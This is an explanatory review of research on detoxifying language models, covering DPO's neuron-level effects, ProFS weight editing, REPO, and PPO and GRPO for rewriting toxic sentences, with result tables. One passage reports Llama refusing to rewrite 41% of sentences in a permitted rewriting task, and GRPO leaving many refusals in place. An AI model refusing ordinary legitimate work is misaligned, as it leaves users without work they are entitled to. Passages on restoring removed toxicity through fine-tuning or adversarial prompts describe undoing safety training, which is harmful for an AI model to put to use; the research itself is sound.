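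Roughly the same shift works for many prompts, partly because a DPO step moves the model's predictions in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models through their internal states, explains that this direction depends on the two tokens and not on the prompt. For longer texts, this holds exactly only at the first token where the preferred and dispreferred texts differ. Different pairs of tokens also give different directions, so a common offset works only if those directions have a lot in common. This is plausible for swear words, but a fixed direction is much less suited to insults made of ordinary words, where the harm depends on the context.

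Lee and colleagues also restored the model's toxic behaviour to about its original level, which confirms that the capability was still there.

### Most of the effect comes from other neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether the drop in the toxic neurons' activity makes the text less toxic. They ran the original model but replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their average values after DPO. If these neurons account for DPO's effect, toxicity should fall about as far as it does after DPO.

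They trained four models on Lee and colleagues' pairs and scored the output with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. They counted as toxic the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors best match the probe:

| Model | Original | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
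| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

In Llama, DPO lowered the toxicity score by 0.255, while patching the toxic neurons lowered it by 0.008, about 3% as much. The share was 2.5% in Gemma, 16.5% in Mistral and 24% in GPT-2. Under a stricter definition, which counts only neurons whose ten most promoted tokens include a toxic one, the share ranges from 0.4% to 20%. Lee and colleagues had studied GPT-2, where toxic neurons explain the largest share of the effect, though still only about a quarter.

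The last column of the table covers far more neurons. How much a neuron adds to the toxicity direction depends on its activation and on whether its value vector points towards that direction or away from it. Yang and colleagues took every neuron whose contribution fell during DPO and sorted them into four groups:

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change during DPO | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
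| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | Adds less toxicity |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero | Subtracts more toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | Subtracts more toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | Adds less toxicity |

Lee and colleagues' account covers only the kind of neurons in the top row. In Llama, each of the four groups holds about a quarter of the neurons, and patching the top row alone lowers toxicity only to 0.488. Adding the bottom row gives 0.465, adding the second row gives 0.391, and patching all four gives 0.278.

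Patching the four groups leaves about 15% of DPO's toxicity reduction unexplained in Llama, but reduces toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger reduction to leaving out the neurons that DPO moved towards toxicity. DPO made between 52% and 58% of neurons contribute less to toxicity and the rest contribute more. When they patched only the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, GPT-2's toxicity score rose to 0.853.

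The patched and DPO models also handle ordinary text differently. On Wikipedia articles, DPO raised Llama's perplexity from about 7 to 15, while patching left it unchanged. But patching lowered the F1 overlap with real Wikipedia continuations more than DPO did, from 0.225 to 0.207, compared with 0.221 for DPO. DPO must therefore change something besides these average activations, perhaps attention or how activations vary from token to token.

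The four groups are also less surprising than they may sound, because they cover every combination of a value vector that points towards or away from toxicity and an activation that is positive or negative. Even if DPO had moved activations at random, about half of the neurons would have fallen into these groups, and patching only that half was almost certain to reduce toxicity. The more important finding is that DPO's net effect is a small imbalance between large numbers of neurons moving in opposite directions.

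A further experiment is better evidence, because it doesn't use the DPO model's activations. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the original model's neurons by 1% each, lowering them in neurons that point towards toxicity and raising them in neurons that point away from it. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, and the other three models scored lower than after DPO. Tiny shifts across the whole network are therefore enough to reduce toxicity at least as much as DPO does. But they also lowered Llama's F1 to 0.196.

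Lee is an author of both papers, and the later one keeps much of the earlier account. DPO barely changes the weights, the toxic value vectors remain, and the change in the residual stream builds up from many small contributions. But the later paper rejects the claim that avoiding a few toxic neurons explains most of the improvement. The offset changes the activity of nearly every neuron, and most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the combined effect of these changes.

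The later account also has a weakness because it treats toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, corresponding roughly to strong swearing, milder insults and sexual words, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards at least one and away from another. Whether a neuron counts as toxic therefore depends on the kind of toxicity.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025), which reduces toxicity by tracing it to the training data, offers separate evidence that DPO leaves toxic processing in place. It examines which tokens each layer of Pythia 1B, another small model, would predict. Both the original model and the DPO version begin to promote toxic tokens at around layer 10. They differ only in the last three layers, where DPO reduces the average probability of toxic tokens from 0.16 to 0.13. DPO had little effect on this model, so the result may not apply where DPO works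 better.

### Neurons that respond to many languages

The neuron-level account may also help explain why DPO with English preference pairs made models less toxic in 17 languages. Li and colleagues looked for toxic neurons in mGPT using a probe trained on English comments. Of the 100 value vectors closest to the probe, 36 belonged to neurons that were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. These 36 are a tiny fraction of the model's 196,608 MLP neurons.

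These neurons are multilingual in two ways. Some of their value vectors promote words for the same concept in several languages. One promotes words for "sex" or "sexual" in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. Their keys also respond to toxic prompts in many languages. After DPO with English pairs, the average activation of these neurons fell in every language tested.

Li and colleagues also lowered the activations of all 36 neurons directly, without training. Average toxicity across the 17 languages dropped from 0.175 to 0.032. They conclude that DPO generalises because it suppresses neurons that the languages share.

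This explains why transfer is stronger for some languages than for others. A neuron is active only if the stream matches its key, so an offset learned in English will work in Spanish if mGPT represents Spanish and English sentences similarly. It will work less well in Korean or Hindi, which mGPT saw less of in training and aligns less closely with English. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found that SFT also transfers better between Indo-European languages than to others, so the pattern isn't specific to DPO.

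Yang and colleagues' objection applies here too. The direct intervention shows that the 36 neurons can control toxicity, but Li and colleagues chose how far to lower them instead of patching in the values that the neurons have after DPO. The share of DPO's effect that these neurons explain in mGPT is therefore unknown. Even if they explain little of it, languages could still share representations, because an offset spread over the whole network can also carry over between languages.

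Their study of 17 languages leaves out those with the least training data. Dan and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that safety training transfers unreliably, especially to languages with little training data or complex word forms.

### Why the model keeps both its abilities and its toxicity

Small changes preserve a model's abilities because each weight has many uses. A value vector that contributes to toxic text may also contribute to harmless text, so a large change to it would affect both. If thousands of vectors each change slightly, each still functions almost as before, and the combined effect is large only in the direction the changes share. A thousand changes of 0.001 add up to 1 if they point in the same direction, but only to about 0.03 if their directions are random.

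DPO leaves the toxicity recoverable because the toxic value vectors are still in the model, and only a modest shift in the residual stream keeps them inactive. Further training or an unusual prompt can cancel that shift without teaching the model anything new. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked" and suspect that this is a downside of preserving the quality of the model's language.

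Researchers disagree about why the changes stay so small. Lee et al. and Yang et al. both suggest the KL penalty is responsible. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) points to a different cause. It examined seven training methods, including DPO and GRPO, on ten models. In each case, training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters and left the rest effectively unchanged. The changed parameters were spread over nearly every weight matrix, which fits with activations shifting throughout the network.

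That paper found that KL penalties had little influence on how many parameters changed. It conjectures that few change mainly because the model is trained on text it was already likely to write. Lee and colleagues' pairs fit this description well, since each preferred text was GPT-2's own most probable continuation. Their low learning rate and early stopping would also have kept the changes small. Nobody seems to have separated the effects of these causes in toxicity training.

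### Cutting the toxic directions out of the weights

If DPO leaves the toxic directions in place, an obvious alternative is to remove them. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, did this without any training. Their method, called ProFS, needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and has three steps:

1. Run both sentences of each pair through the model and subtract the non-toxic one's internal vector from the toxic one's. Then remove from these differences the direction of the average non-toxic sentence, which mostly represents common words and punctuation.
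2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a table of numbers, to extract the few directions along which the pairs differ most. For GPT-2, two directions were enough, and both correspond to swear words.
3. Remove these directions from the MLP value weights in the upper layers.

With v₁ to v_k as the toxic directions and W as a layer's value weights, the edit is:

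W(edited) = (I − P) W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_k v_kᵀ

For example, if the toxic direction were the first axis of a two-dimensional space, a value vector of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The neuron could still add as much as before along the other axis.

Step 1, removing the average direction, is essential. Without it, the edit cut GPT-2's toxicity to 9.9%, but perplexity rose from about 30 to 95 and the model wrote nonsense.

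Uppaal and colleagues also derived a link between ProFS and DPO. In a simplified model with one layer of weights, the first DPO step depends on the difference between the two texts in each pair, averaged over the pairs. This average contains the toxic directions, mixed with noise from the texts' other differences. DPO needs many pairs for the noise to average out, whereas ProFS extracts the main directions at once. In GPT-2, DPO's first gradients overlapped with the directions that ProFS found, and the overlap grew with the number of pairs.

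With 50 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity from 48.0% to 30.6%, while DPO left it at 47.4%. The best-known experiment tested what happens when some of the labels are wrong. Uppaal and colleagues took 500 pairs and swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in a share of them:

| Pairs with swapped labels | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
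| 30% | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

ProFS is stable under label swaps because its main directions depend only on the sum of the products ddᵀ over all pairs, where d is the difference within a pair. Swapping a pair's labels turns d into −d, but (−d)(−d)ᵀ equals ddᵀ, so the product stays the same. The swap's only effect is a slight change in the average that step 1 removes.

ProFS's robustness to swapped labels is narrower than it looks, because it comes from hardly using the labels. The method removes the main difference between the two halves of the pairs, whichever half is toxic. If the toxic texts also tended to be about a different subject, ProFS could remove part of the model's ability to write about that subject, and correct labels would not help. DPO has to use the labels, and when half of them are swapped they carry no information about which text is better, so toxicity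 should be expected to return to roughly its original level.

The comparison also favours ProFS because 500 pairs are few for DPO. In this experiment DPO reduced toxicity by 22% and ProFS by 44%. Yang and colleagues used all 24,576 pairs and cut GPT-2's toxicity by 61% with DPO. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the two studies had different starting scores, but they suggest that ProFS's advantage is that it needs little data. ProFS also raised perplexity more, to 32.5 compared with 29.8 for DPO.

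### Making toxic text look like harmless text inside the model

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, a training method that directly targets the model's internal representations. REPO uses the same kind of pairs as DPO but a different loss. Part of this loss is a KL penalty at every token of the non-toxic text, which keeps the model close to the original on that text.

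The other part uses a small extra network, the discriminator, which classifies the model's internal vector for each token as coming from a toxic or a non-toxic continuation. The language model is trained to make this classification fail. The next word depends only on the final internal vector, so if both continuations had the same vectors, the model could not continue one toxically and the other harmlessly. The KL penalty prevents the trivial solution of giving all text similar vectors.

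On the dispreferred samples of the pair dataset, GPT-2 small had a toxicity of 0.282 originally, 0.151 after DPO and 0.096 after REPO. On the challenge prompts, REPO cut the model's toxicity from 0.51 to 0.21, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed close to the original. Gemma 2B's accuracy on MMLU was 41.8% before training and 42.2% after either method.

REPO changed the weights much more than DPO did, particularly from the middle layers onward. In an example that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues examined token by token, REPO's changes to the internal vectors were concentrated on the toxic words, while DPO's were weaker and spread over the whole sentence. Across all the toxic samples, both methods changed activations most in neurons that point strongly towards or away from toxicity. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between a neuron's toxicity and its change in activation,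 but this may be because they measured signed changes, so large increases and decreases could have cancelled out.

To test whether the toxicity would return, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the detoxified models on a few toxic examples. The scores are for the challenge prompts:

| Model | Original | DPO, before and after fine-tuning | REPO, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.224 → 0.357 | 0.206 → 0.294 |
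| Gemma 2B | 0.486 | 0.244 → 0.304 | 0.215 → 0.257 |

GPT-2 trained with DPO regained 46% of the toxicity it had lost, compared with 29% when trained with REPO. For Gemma, the figures were 25% and about 15%. REPO therefore makes the toxicity harder to recover but doesn't eliminate it. The gap was much wider for prompts optimised to provoke abuse. These raised the DPO-trained GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.660, higher than the original model's, while the REPO-trained version's score stayed at 0.208. The same attack raised the DPO-trained Gemma's score only to 0.269.

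These results suggest that a model can keep its language quality even when training does more than mask its toxicity. REPO changed the model more than DPO did, but perplexity and MMLU scores stayed about the same as before training. However, the evidence comes from small base models and one toxicity classifier, and none of the tests involved rewriting text.

Rewriting toxic text could be a harder test. REPO raised GPT-2 small's perplexity on toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8. This is the intended effect, since a model that assigns abuse a low probability is unlikely to write it. But a model that rewrites an abusive sentence has to separate the insult from the claim. If it represents "moron" and "person" almost identically, it may have trouble recognising what to remove and how much scorn to keep. DPO's shallower changes could be an advantage here, but no one appears to have compared DPO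 and REPO on rewriting.

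## How GRPO learns from a group of scored rewrites

DPO needs pairs of texts before training starts, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores of new text that the policy writes during training. For the rewriting task, reinforcement learning therefore requires only toxic sentences, which are easy to collect, and a way to score rewrites. It doesn't need polite versions of those sentences, which take human work to produce.

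### PPO with a toxicity classifier

Before GRPO, the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text written so far. A token's advantage is roughly how much it improves on that prediction. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

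PPO does well on the continuation task by the standard scores. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that PPO cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.044. Perplexity also fell, from 25.6 to 14.3, and variety in two-token sequences fell from 0.87 to 0.80, so the model had probably become more predictable too.

An early example for the rewriting task is ToxiCleanse RL, an entry in the TextDetox 2024 competition that Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024) describe in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*. They first used SFT to train a variant of Mistral 7B on the competition's English and Russian pairs. They then trained it further using PPO with this reward for a rewrite y of a sentence x:

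R(x, y) = r(y) − β log [ policy(y | x) / SFT model(y | x) ]

Here r(y) is a toxicity classifier's raw score for the non-toxic class. A clean sentence might get +3.5 and a toxic one −2.8. The second term is the KL penalty, with the SFT model as the reference. The paper's introduction describes a reward based on both similarity and toxicity, but this formula has no similarity term, so only the KL penalty helps preserve meaning. The conclusion proposes adding a similarity term in future work.

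The table gives scores on the competition's development set. Its J score replaces fluency with ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences a rewrite shares with a human rewrite.

| Model | STA | SIM | ChrF | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, SFT | 0.796 | 0.875 | 0.745 | 0.518 |
| English, SFT then PPO | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.760 | 0.541 |
| Russian, SFT | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.760 | 0.470 |
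| Russian, SFT then PPO | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.499 |

Most of these gains were in similarity and ChrF, which the reward didn't measure. The reward was for non-toxicity, but STA barely changed in English and didn't change in Russian. Extra training on the same kind of sentences may have helped for reasons unrelated to the reward, or the differences may be noise. Human judges rated 100 of the system's rewrites in each language and gave it 0.89 in English, the second-best score, and 0.70 in Russian, the seventh-best. They rated only the final system, so their scores can't be used to separate the effects of PPO and SFT.

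Yu and colleagues (2025) seem to have been the first to use GRPO for rewriting toxic text. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) had applied GRPO to safety a few months before, but to make models answer adversarial prompts safely. Yu and colleagues also describe their method as the first to bring reinforcement learning to detoxification, but ToxiCleanse RL came a year earlier. They also claim to be the first to optimise detoxification and meaning together, but a related paper by Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, had already used PPO with a weighted sum of similarity and appropriateness to rewrite offensive or overheated arguments.

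### The algorithm

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a DeepSeek paper about training a model to solve mathematics problems, introduced GRPO to eliminate PPO's value model. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward normally arrives only at the end of a text. GRPO replaces these predictions with a simpler baseline, the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt.

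One round of training has five steps:

1. **Sampling.** A frozen copy of the current policy, called the old policy, writes a group of G outputs for a prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 outputs per problem.
2. **Scoring.** The reward gives each output i a number, rᵢ.
3. **Advantage.** The advantage of output i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group). Every token in the output gets this same advantage.
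4. **Clipped update.** For each token, the training program computes ratio = policy(token) / old policy(token), where both probabilities depend on the preceding text. It then changes the weights to increase min( ratio × Aᵢ, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ), averaged over the tokens of each output and then over the group.
5. **KL penalty.** The program subtracts β times an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

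The clip function in step 4 limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage no longer increases the objective once that probability is 20% higher than under the old policy, and lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage no longer does so once it is 20% lower. In the next round, the updated policy becomes the old policy and generates new samples, so the limits are measured from its probabilities.

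DeepSeekMath's training made only one update per batch of samples. The policy and the old policy are then still identical when the program computes the update, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The update changes each token's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) therefore describes GRPO as a reweighted form of SFT, in which the model trains on its own outputs, with positive weights on those that score above the group's average and negative weights on those that score below it.

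The KL estimate in step 5 also works token by token. With q = reference(token) / policy(token), it is

KL estimate = q − log q − 1

This estimate is never negative, and it is zero when the two models agree. Its average over tokens the policy writes is the KL divergence, because q averages 1 over those tokens, so q − 1 averages zero and only the average of −log q remains. In the earlier example, the reference model gives two outputs 50% each and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. The estimate is 0.143 for the common output and 2.391 for the rare one, so its average under the policy is 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 2.391 ≈ 0.37, which matches the exact divergence. ToxiCleanse RL subtracted its penalty from the reward, but GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward, so it doesn't distort the comparison within the group.

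In steps 4 and 5, Yu and colleagues instead write the ratio as policy(token) / reference(token), where the reference is their frozen SFT model. Clipping then limits the total movement since SFT rather than the movement in one round. A token that starts with a probability of 10% would stop gaining at 12%, whereas the original formula lets it rise to 12% in the first round, 14.4% in the second, and past 60% after ten. The KL estimate is also no longer correct on average. In the example with two outputs, it averages 0.27 instead of 0.37. However, they trained with TRL, a widely used open-source library, so their code may follow the original formula.

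### A group of four rewrites

Yu and colleagues' reward adds a toxicity classifier's probability that the output is clean to the output's similarity to the source, with five times as much weight on the classifier:

reward = 5 × NonToxic + Sim

Suppose the source is "so why would anyone believe this moron?" and the policy writes four rewrites, with invented but plausible scores:

| Output | NonToxic | Sim | Reward | Advantage |
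|---|---|---|---|---|
| so why would anyone trust this moron? | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.45 | −1.72 |
| so why would anyone believe this person? | 0.95 | 0.85 | 5.60 | +0.69 |
| who is this person? | 0.98 | 0.60 | 5.50 | +0.63 |
| The library opens at nine on Saturdays | 0.99 | 0.15 | 5.10 | +0.40 |

The mean reward is 4.41 and the standard deviation is 1.72. The sentence about the library scores above the mean because the insult's low reward brings the mean down, so training makes that sentence more likely. Training raises the probability of the faithful rewrite more, but its reward is barely higher than that of the rewrite that drops half the message. *AMEND* (2026), which describes a system for choosing among candidate rewrites, notes that linear composite scores generally have this weakness, since a rewrite that changes the topic completely can still reach an acceptable total.

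The library sentence gets a very different advantage in a group without the insult. If a second copy of the faithful rewrite replaces the insult, the mean rises to 5.45 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.21. The advantages become +0.73 for each faithful rewrite, +0.24 for the half-message and −1.70 for the library sentence. Similarity therefore has little influence on the advantages while groups still contain insults, and much more once nearly everything the policy writes is clean. A policy that is mostly polite from the start learns faithfulness much better from the same reward.

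Giving every token in an output the same advantage also has a drawback. The insult and the faithful rewrite both open with "so why would anyone". In the first group, those words receive −1.72 from one text and +0.69 from the other, so the update makes them less likely, although they are harmless and help express the question. An identical opening cancels out of the margin in DPO, but the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so there it cancels only if every output shares it. Such errors may average out over many groups, but four samples give a noisy signal about which words lowered the score.

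### Training on 20% of the human rewrites

Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in two stages. The first, which they call a cold start, is SFT on a small part of ParaDetox. They drew 2,186 pairs, 20% of the training set, and dropped those in which the rewrite's similarity to the source was below 0.5, leaving 2,011. The filter removes human rewrites that lose the point of the source. In one example pair from their paper, the source is a complaint that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to an unrepentant rapist than to a married homosexual, and the rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people".

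The second stage runs GRPO on all the toxic sentences in the training set, without the human rewrites. For each sentence, the policy writes four candidates at a temperature of 2.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a value of 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 between two tokens into 3 to 1. The four candidates are therefore more likely to differ, which GRPO needs. The prompt tells the model to remove insults, threats and so on while keeping the original viewpoint and emotional tone. It also tells the model to remove "politically sensitive material", which could conflict with keeping the viewpoint.

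The reward in this stage depends on labels, although Yu and colleagues call the stage annotation-free. They trained the toxicity classifier, a small BERT network, on "the training set", which seems to mean ParaDetox. If so, the classifier's clean examples were human rewrites, and the method used more than the reported 20% of them.

These are the results on the 671 ParaDetox test sentences, in percent:

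| System | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.38 | 59.15 | 97.62 | 54.70 |
| BART model from the ParaDetox paper | 90.31 | 85.77 | 88.97 | 67.83 |
| Llama, SFT on all pairs | 86.14 | 83.12 | 93.14 | 65.36 |
| Llama, filtered SFT then GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
| Qwen, SFT on all pairs | 90.31 | 83.05 | 90.16 | 66.94 |
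| Qwen, filtered SFT then GRPO | 93.74 | 83.93 | 87.33 | 68.26 |

DetoxLLM is a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on pairs written by ChatGPT. It removes toxicity about as well as the GRPO-trained Llama but rewrites far more of each sentence.

GRPO raises J by removing more toxicity. For Llama, STA is almost ten points higher than with SFT on all pairs, while similarity is slightly lower and fluency, which the reward omits, is nearly five points lower. Qwen's changes are smaller but follow the same pattern, except that its similarity is slightly higher. This suggests that GRPO made the models more thorough at removing toxicity with almost no loss of similarity, but no better at preserving meaning.

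The lead over older systems on this test set is less secure. BART is a much smaller model from 2019, and the version that Logacheva and colleagues trained on human rewrites has a J within two points of the best GRPO model's 69.61. With 671 sentences, chance can move J by a point or so. The 69.61 is also the best of several attempts. Yu and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data, the similarity threshold and the reward weight. The best row in each comparison repeats the main test result, so they appear to have compared the settings on the test set. J ranged from 64.5 to 68.5 under the eight other settings, and seven of them scored below the BART model.

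The evidence from other datasets is stronger. Yu and colleagues tested the same models, without retraining, on sentences from DetoxLLM's dataset and from another collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face:

| System | DetoxLLM: STA | SIM | J | Hugging Face: STA | SIM | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART model from the ParaDetox paper | 59.27 | 84.20 | 41.43 | 78.00 | 91.92 | 65.50 |
| Llama, SFT on all pairs | 64.49 | 78.46 | 44.47 | 86.40 | 83.88 | 68.73 |
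| Llama, filtered SFT then GRPO | 71.02 | 83.29 | 51.34 | 89.00 | 85.43 | 72.65 |
| Qwen, SFT on all pairs | 64.49 | 76.45 | 40.57 | 83.20 | 86.02 | 65.60 |
| Qwen, filtered SFT then GRPO | 73.89 | 79.57 | 51.94 | 91.20 | 84.09 | 71.39 |

Here the GRPO models beat the BART model by 6 to 11 points and their SFT counterparts by 4 to 11, and in three of the four comparisons with SFT, similarity rises along with STA. Yu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. That may be right, but the models also differed in their training data. The SFT models trained on all the pairs, good and bad, while the GRPO models started from a small filtered set. Yu and colleagues give no scores for the cold-start models before GRPO, so some of the improvement could come from training on fewer and cleaner pairs.

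On the DetoxLLM sentences, which contain web addresses, usernames and emoji, more than a quarter of the GRPO models' rewrites were still toxic. Yu and colleagues add that their models are weak on implicit toxicity, which was rare in the training data.

### Why GRPO needs a model that sometimes succeeds

GRPO changes the probabilities of texts the policy has just generated. If the policy never generates a polite and faithful rewrite, no reward can reinforce one. SFT doesn't have this limit because its example rewrites come from outside the policy.

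Yu and colleagues measured how much this matters by removing parts of their method for Llama:

| Training | STA | SIM | FL | J | Refusals out of 671 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 58.27 | 52.44 | 98.98 | 30.16 | 278 |
| GRPO only | 78.09 | 70.24 | 96.86 | 52.73 | 99 |
| Unfiltered SFT, then GRPO | 94.78 | 82.32 | 87.18 | 67.61 | not given |
| Filtered SFT, then GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 | not given |

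SIM and FL exclude refusals, while STA and J again count them as failures. Without training, Llama refused to rewrite 41% of the sentences. It removed the toxicity in 391 of the 393 it did rewrite, but the results had little in common with the source. GRPO alone made the model answer more often and stay closer to the source. The share of clean answers fell to about 92%, probably because lighter edits leave more insults in place. J rose by more than 22 points without any human rewrites, but was still about 15 points lower than with a cold start.

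The 99 refusals probably remained because the reward formula has no specific penalty for refusing. "I can't help with that request" is clean and off-topic, so it should score about as well as the sentence about the library. In a group with one insulting rewrite, a refusal could even get a positive advantage. If all four candidates are refusals, the group contains no answer to reinforce.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes the same limit in a study of whether GRPO teaches models harmful strategies when those strategies earn high rewards. GRPO can reinforce only what a model already generates consistently, so earlier safety training filters what the model can learn. This helps when it blocks harmful strategies, but in text detoxification it can stop a model from learning to handle an abusive sentence at all.

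The size of the group matters too. Suppose each output simply succeeds or fails, with rewards of 1 and 0. If all the outputs succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, the advantages are zero, and the group teaches nothing except through the KL penalty. The chance of a mixed group depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Success rate per output | Mixed group, 4 outputs | Mixed group, 64 outputs |
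|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 4% | 47% |

With four outputs per prompt, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would learn from only about one prompt in 25. DeepSeekMath's 64 outputs make rare successes far more useful but require 16 times as much sampling. Some developers discard uninformative prompts in advance. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which trains a model to detect harmful content, samples several answers to each input after SFT and keeps the input for GRPO only if some answers are right and others wrong.

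The table also suggests that too much SFT could hurt, since a model that always succeeds has as few mixed groups as one that always fails. Yu and colleagues offer this explanation for their results with different amounts of cold-start data:

| Share of ParaDetox pairs in the cold start | STA | SIM | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.08 | 82.27 | 68.54 |
| 20% | 95.98 | 82.39 | 69.61 |
| 30% | 94.78 | 82.60 | 67.29 |
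| 40% | 95.23 | 82.20 | 67.33 |

The explanation doesn't fit the paper's reward very well. The reward is a sum of continuous scores, so four outputs rarely tie. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies small differences. Four good rewrites with rewards of 5.59, 5.60, 5.61 and 5.62 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The update is as strong as in a group with real differences, but it may reward only quirks of the classifier and the similarity model. Excessive SFT could therefore still do harm by replacing useful comparisons with trivial ones.

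The differences may also be mostly noise. When Yu and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the cold start gained only 83 pairs, yet J fell from 69.61 to 64.53. Removing the filter added another 92 pairs, which are presumably worse, but J was 67.61. If bad pairs were the cause, the unfiltered version should have done worst. Variation of several points between runs would explain both this pattern and the whole range in the table above. A cold start of around a thousand pairs therefore seems to be enough, with no clear benefit from quadrupling it.

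Prompting an instruction-tuned model can also produce a policy that sometimes succeeds, without SFT. In their 2024 work on arguments, Ziegenbein and colleagues had no human rewrites to train on. They compared four language models under different prompts and chose an instruction-tuned Llama model because its rewrites already had the best balance of appropriateness, similarity and fluency. They then trained that prompted model with PPO.

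### Work with GRPO in 2026

The closest successor for rewriting is *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* by Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026). Its task is broader than detoxification, because an argument can also be inappropriate for being unserious or hard to understand. Ziegenbein and colleagues used GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model as Yu and colleagues, but without an SFT stage, since a detailed prompt with an example was enough to start from. The policy proposes separate edits to an argument, so a writer could accept or reject each one.

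For each argument, the policy wrote eight such lists, and training used more than 568,000 lists in total. The loss was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by each output's length. The original divides by length, which spreads an output's advantage over all its tokens, so a long bad output receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one. Half of the reward was the share of edits that passed automatic checks for similarity, fluency and a human-like pattern of changes. The other half was an appropriateness classifier's score for the argument with only the passing edits applied.

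The share of edits that passed every check rose from 54% to 67%, and the share that stayed similar enough to the original sentence rose from 82% to 92%. But the share of edited arguments that the classifier accepted rose only from 40% to 42%. Ziegenbein and colleagues also ran GRPO with the appropriateness classifier as the only reward. That model made 90% of the arguments acceptable, but the similarity of the whole text to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.33, where 1 means identical.

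PPO had produced the same pattern two years earlier. With appropriateness as the only reward, it raised the share of acceptable arguments from 62% to 96% and cut similarity from 0.62 to 0.25. GRPO needs less compute than PPO because it has no value model, but these results give no reason to think it preserves meaning any better when the reward doesn't measure it.

Researchers have been slower to use GRPO for the continuation task. The nearest example is *BiasGRPO* (2026), which trains a model to reduce social bias and uses RealToxicityPrompts only as one of its tests. On that test, GRPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.028 to 0.020, while DPO lowered it to 0.023 and PPO to 0.026. The original model's score was already low, so there was little toxicity to remove.

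Other recent papers train GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open model, with a hate-speech classifier as the reward. *RL-IF* (2026) uses a KL penalty and trains the model on 30-token continuations of moderately to highly toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It then scores the trained model with a separate classifier, in case the model has learned to score well only on the first. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses standard PPO as its baseline and scores the results with four classifiers. Its best methods, which select what the model learns from at each update, left about a tenth as much toxicity as standard PPO on all four.

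## How meaning enters the reward and what it costs

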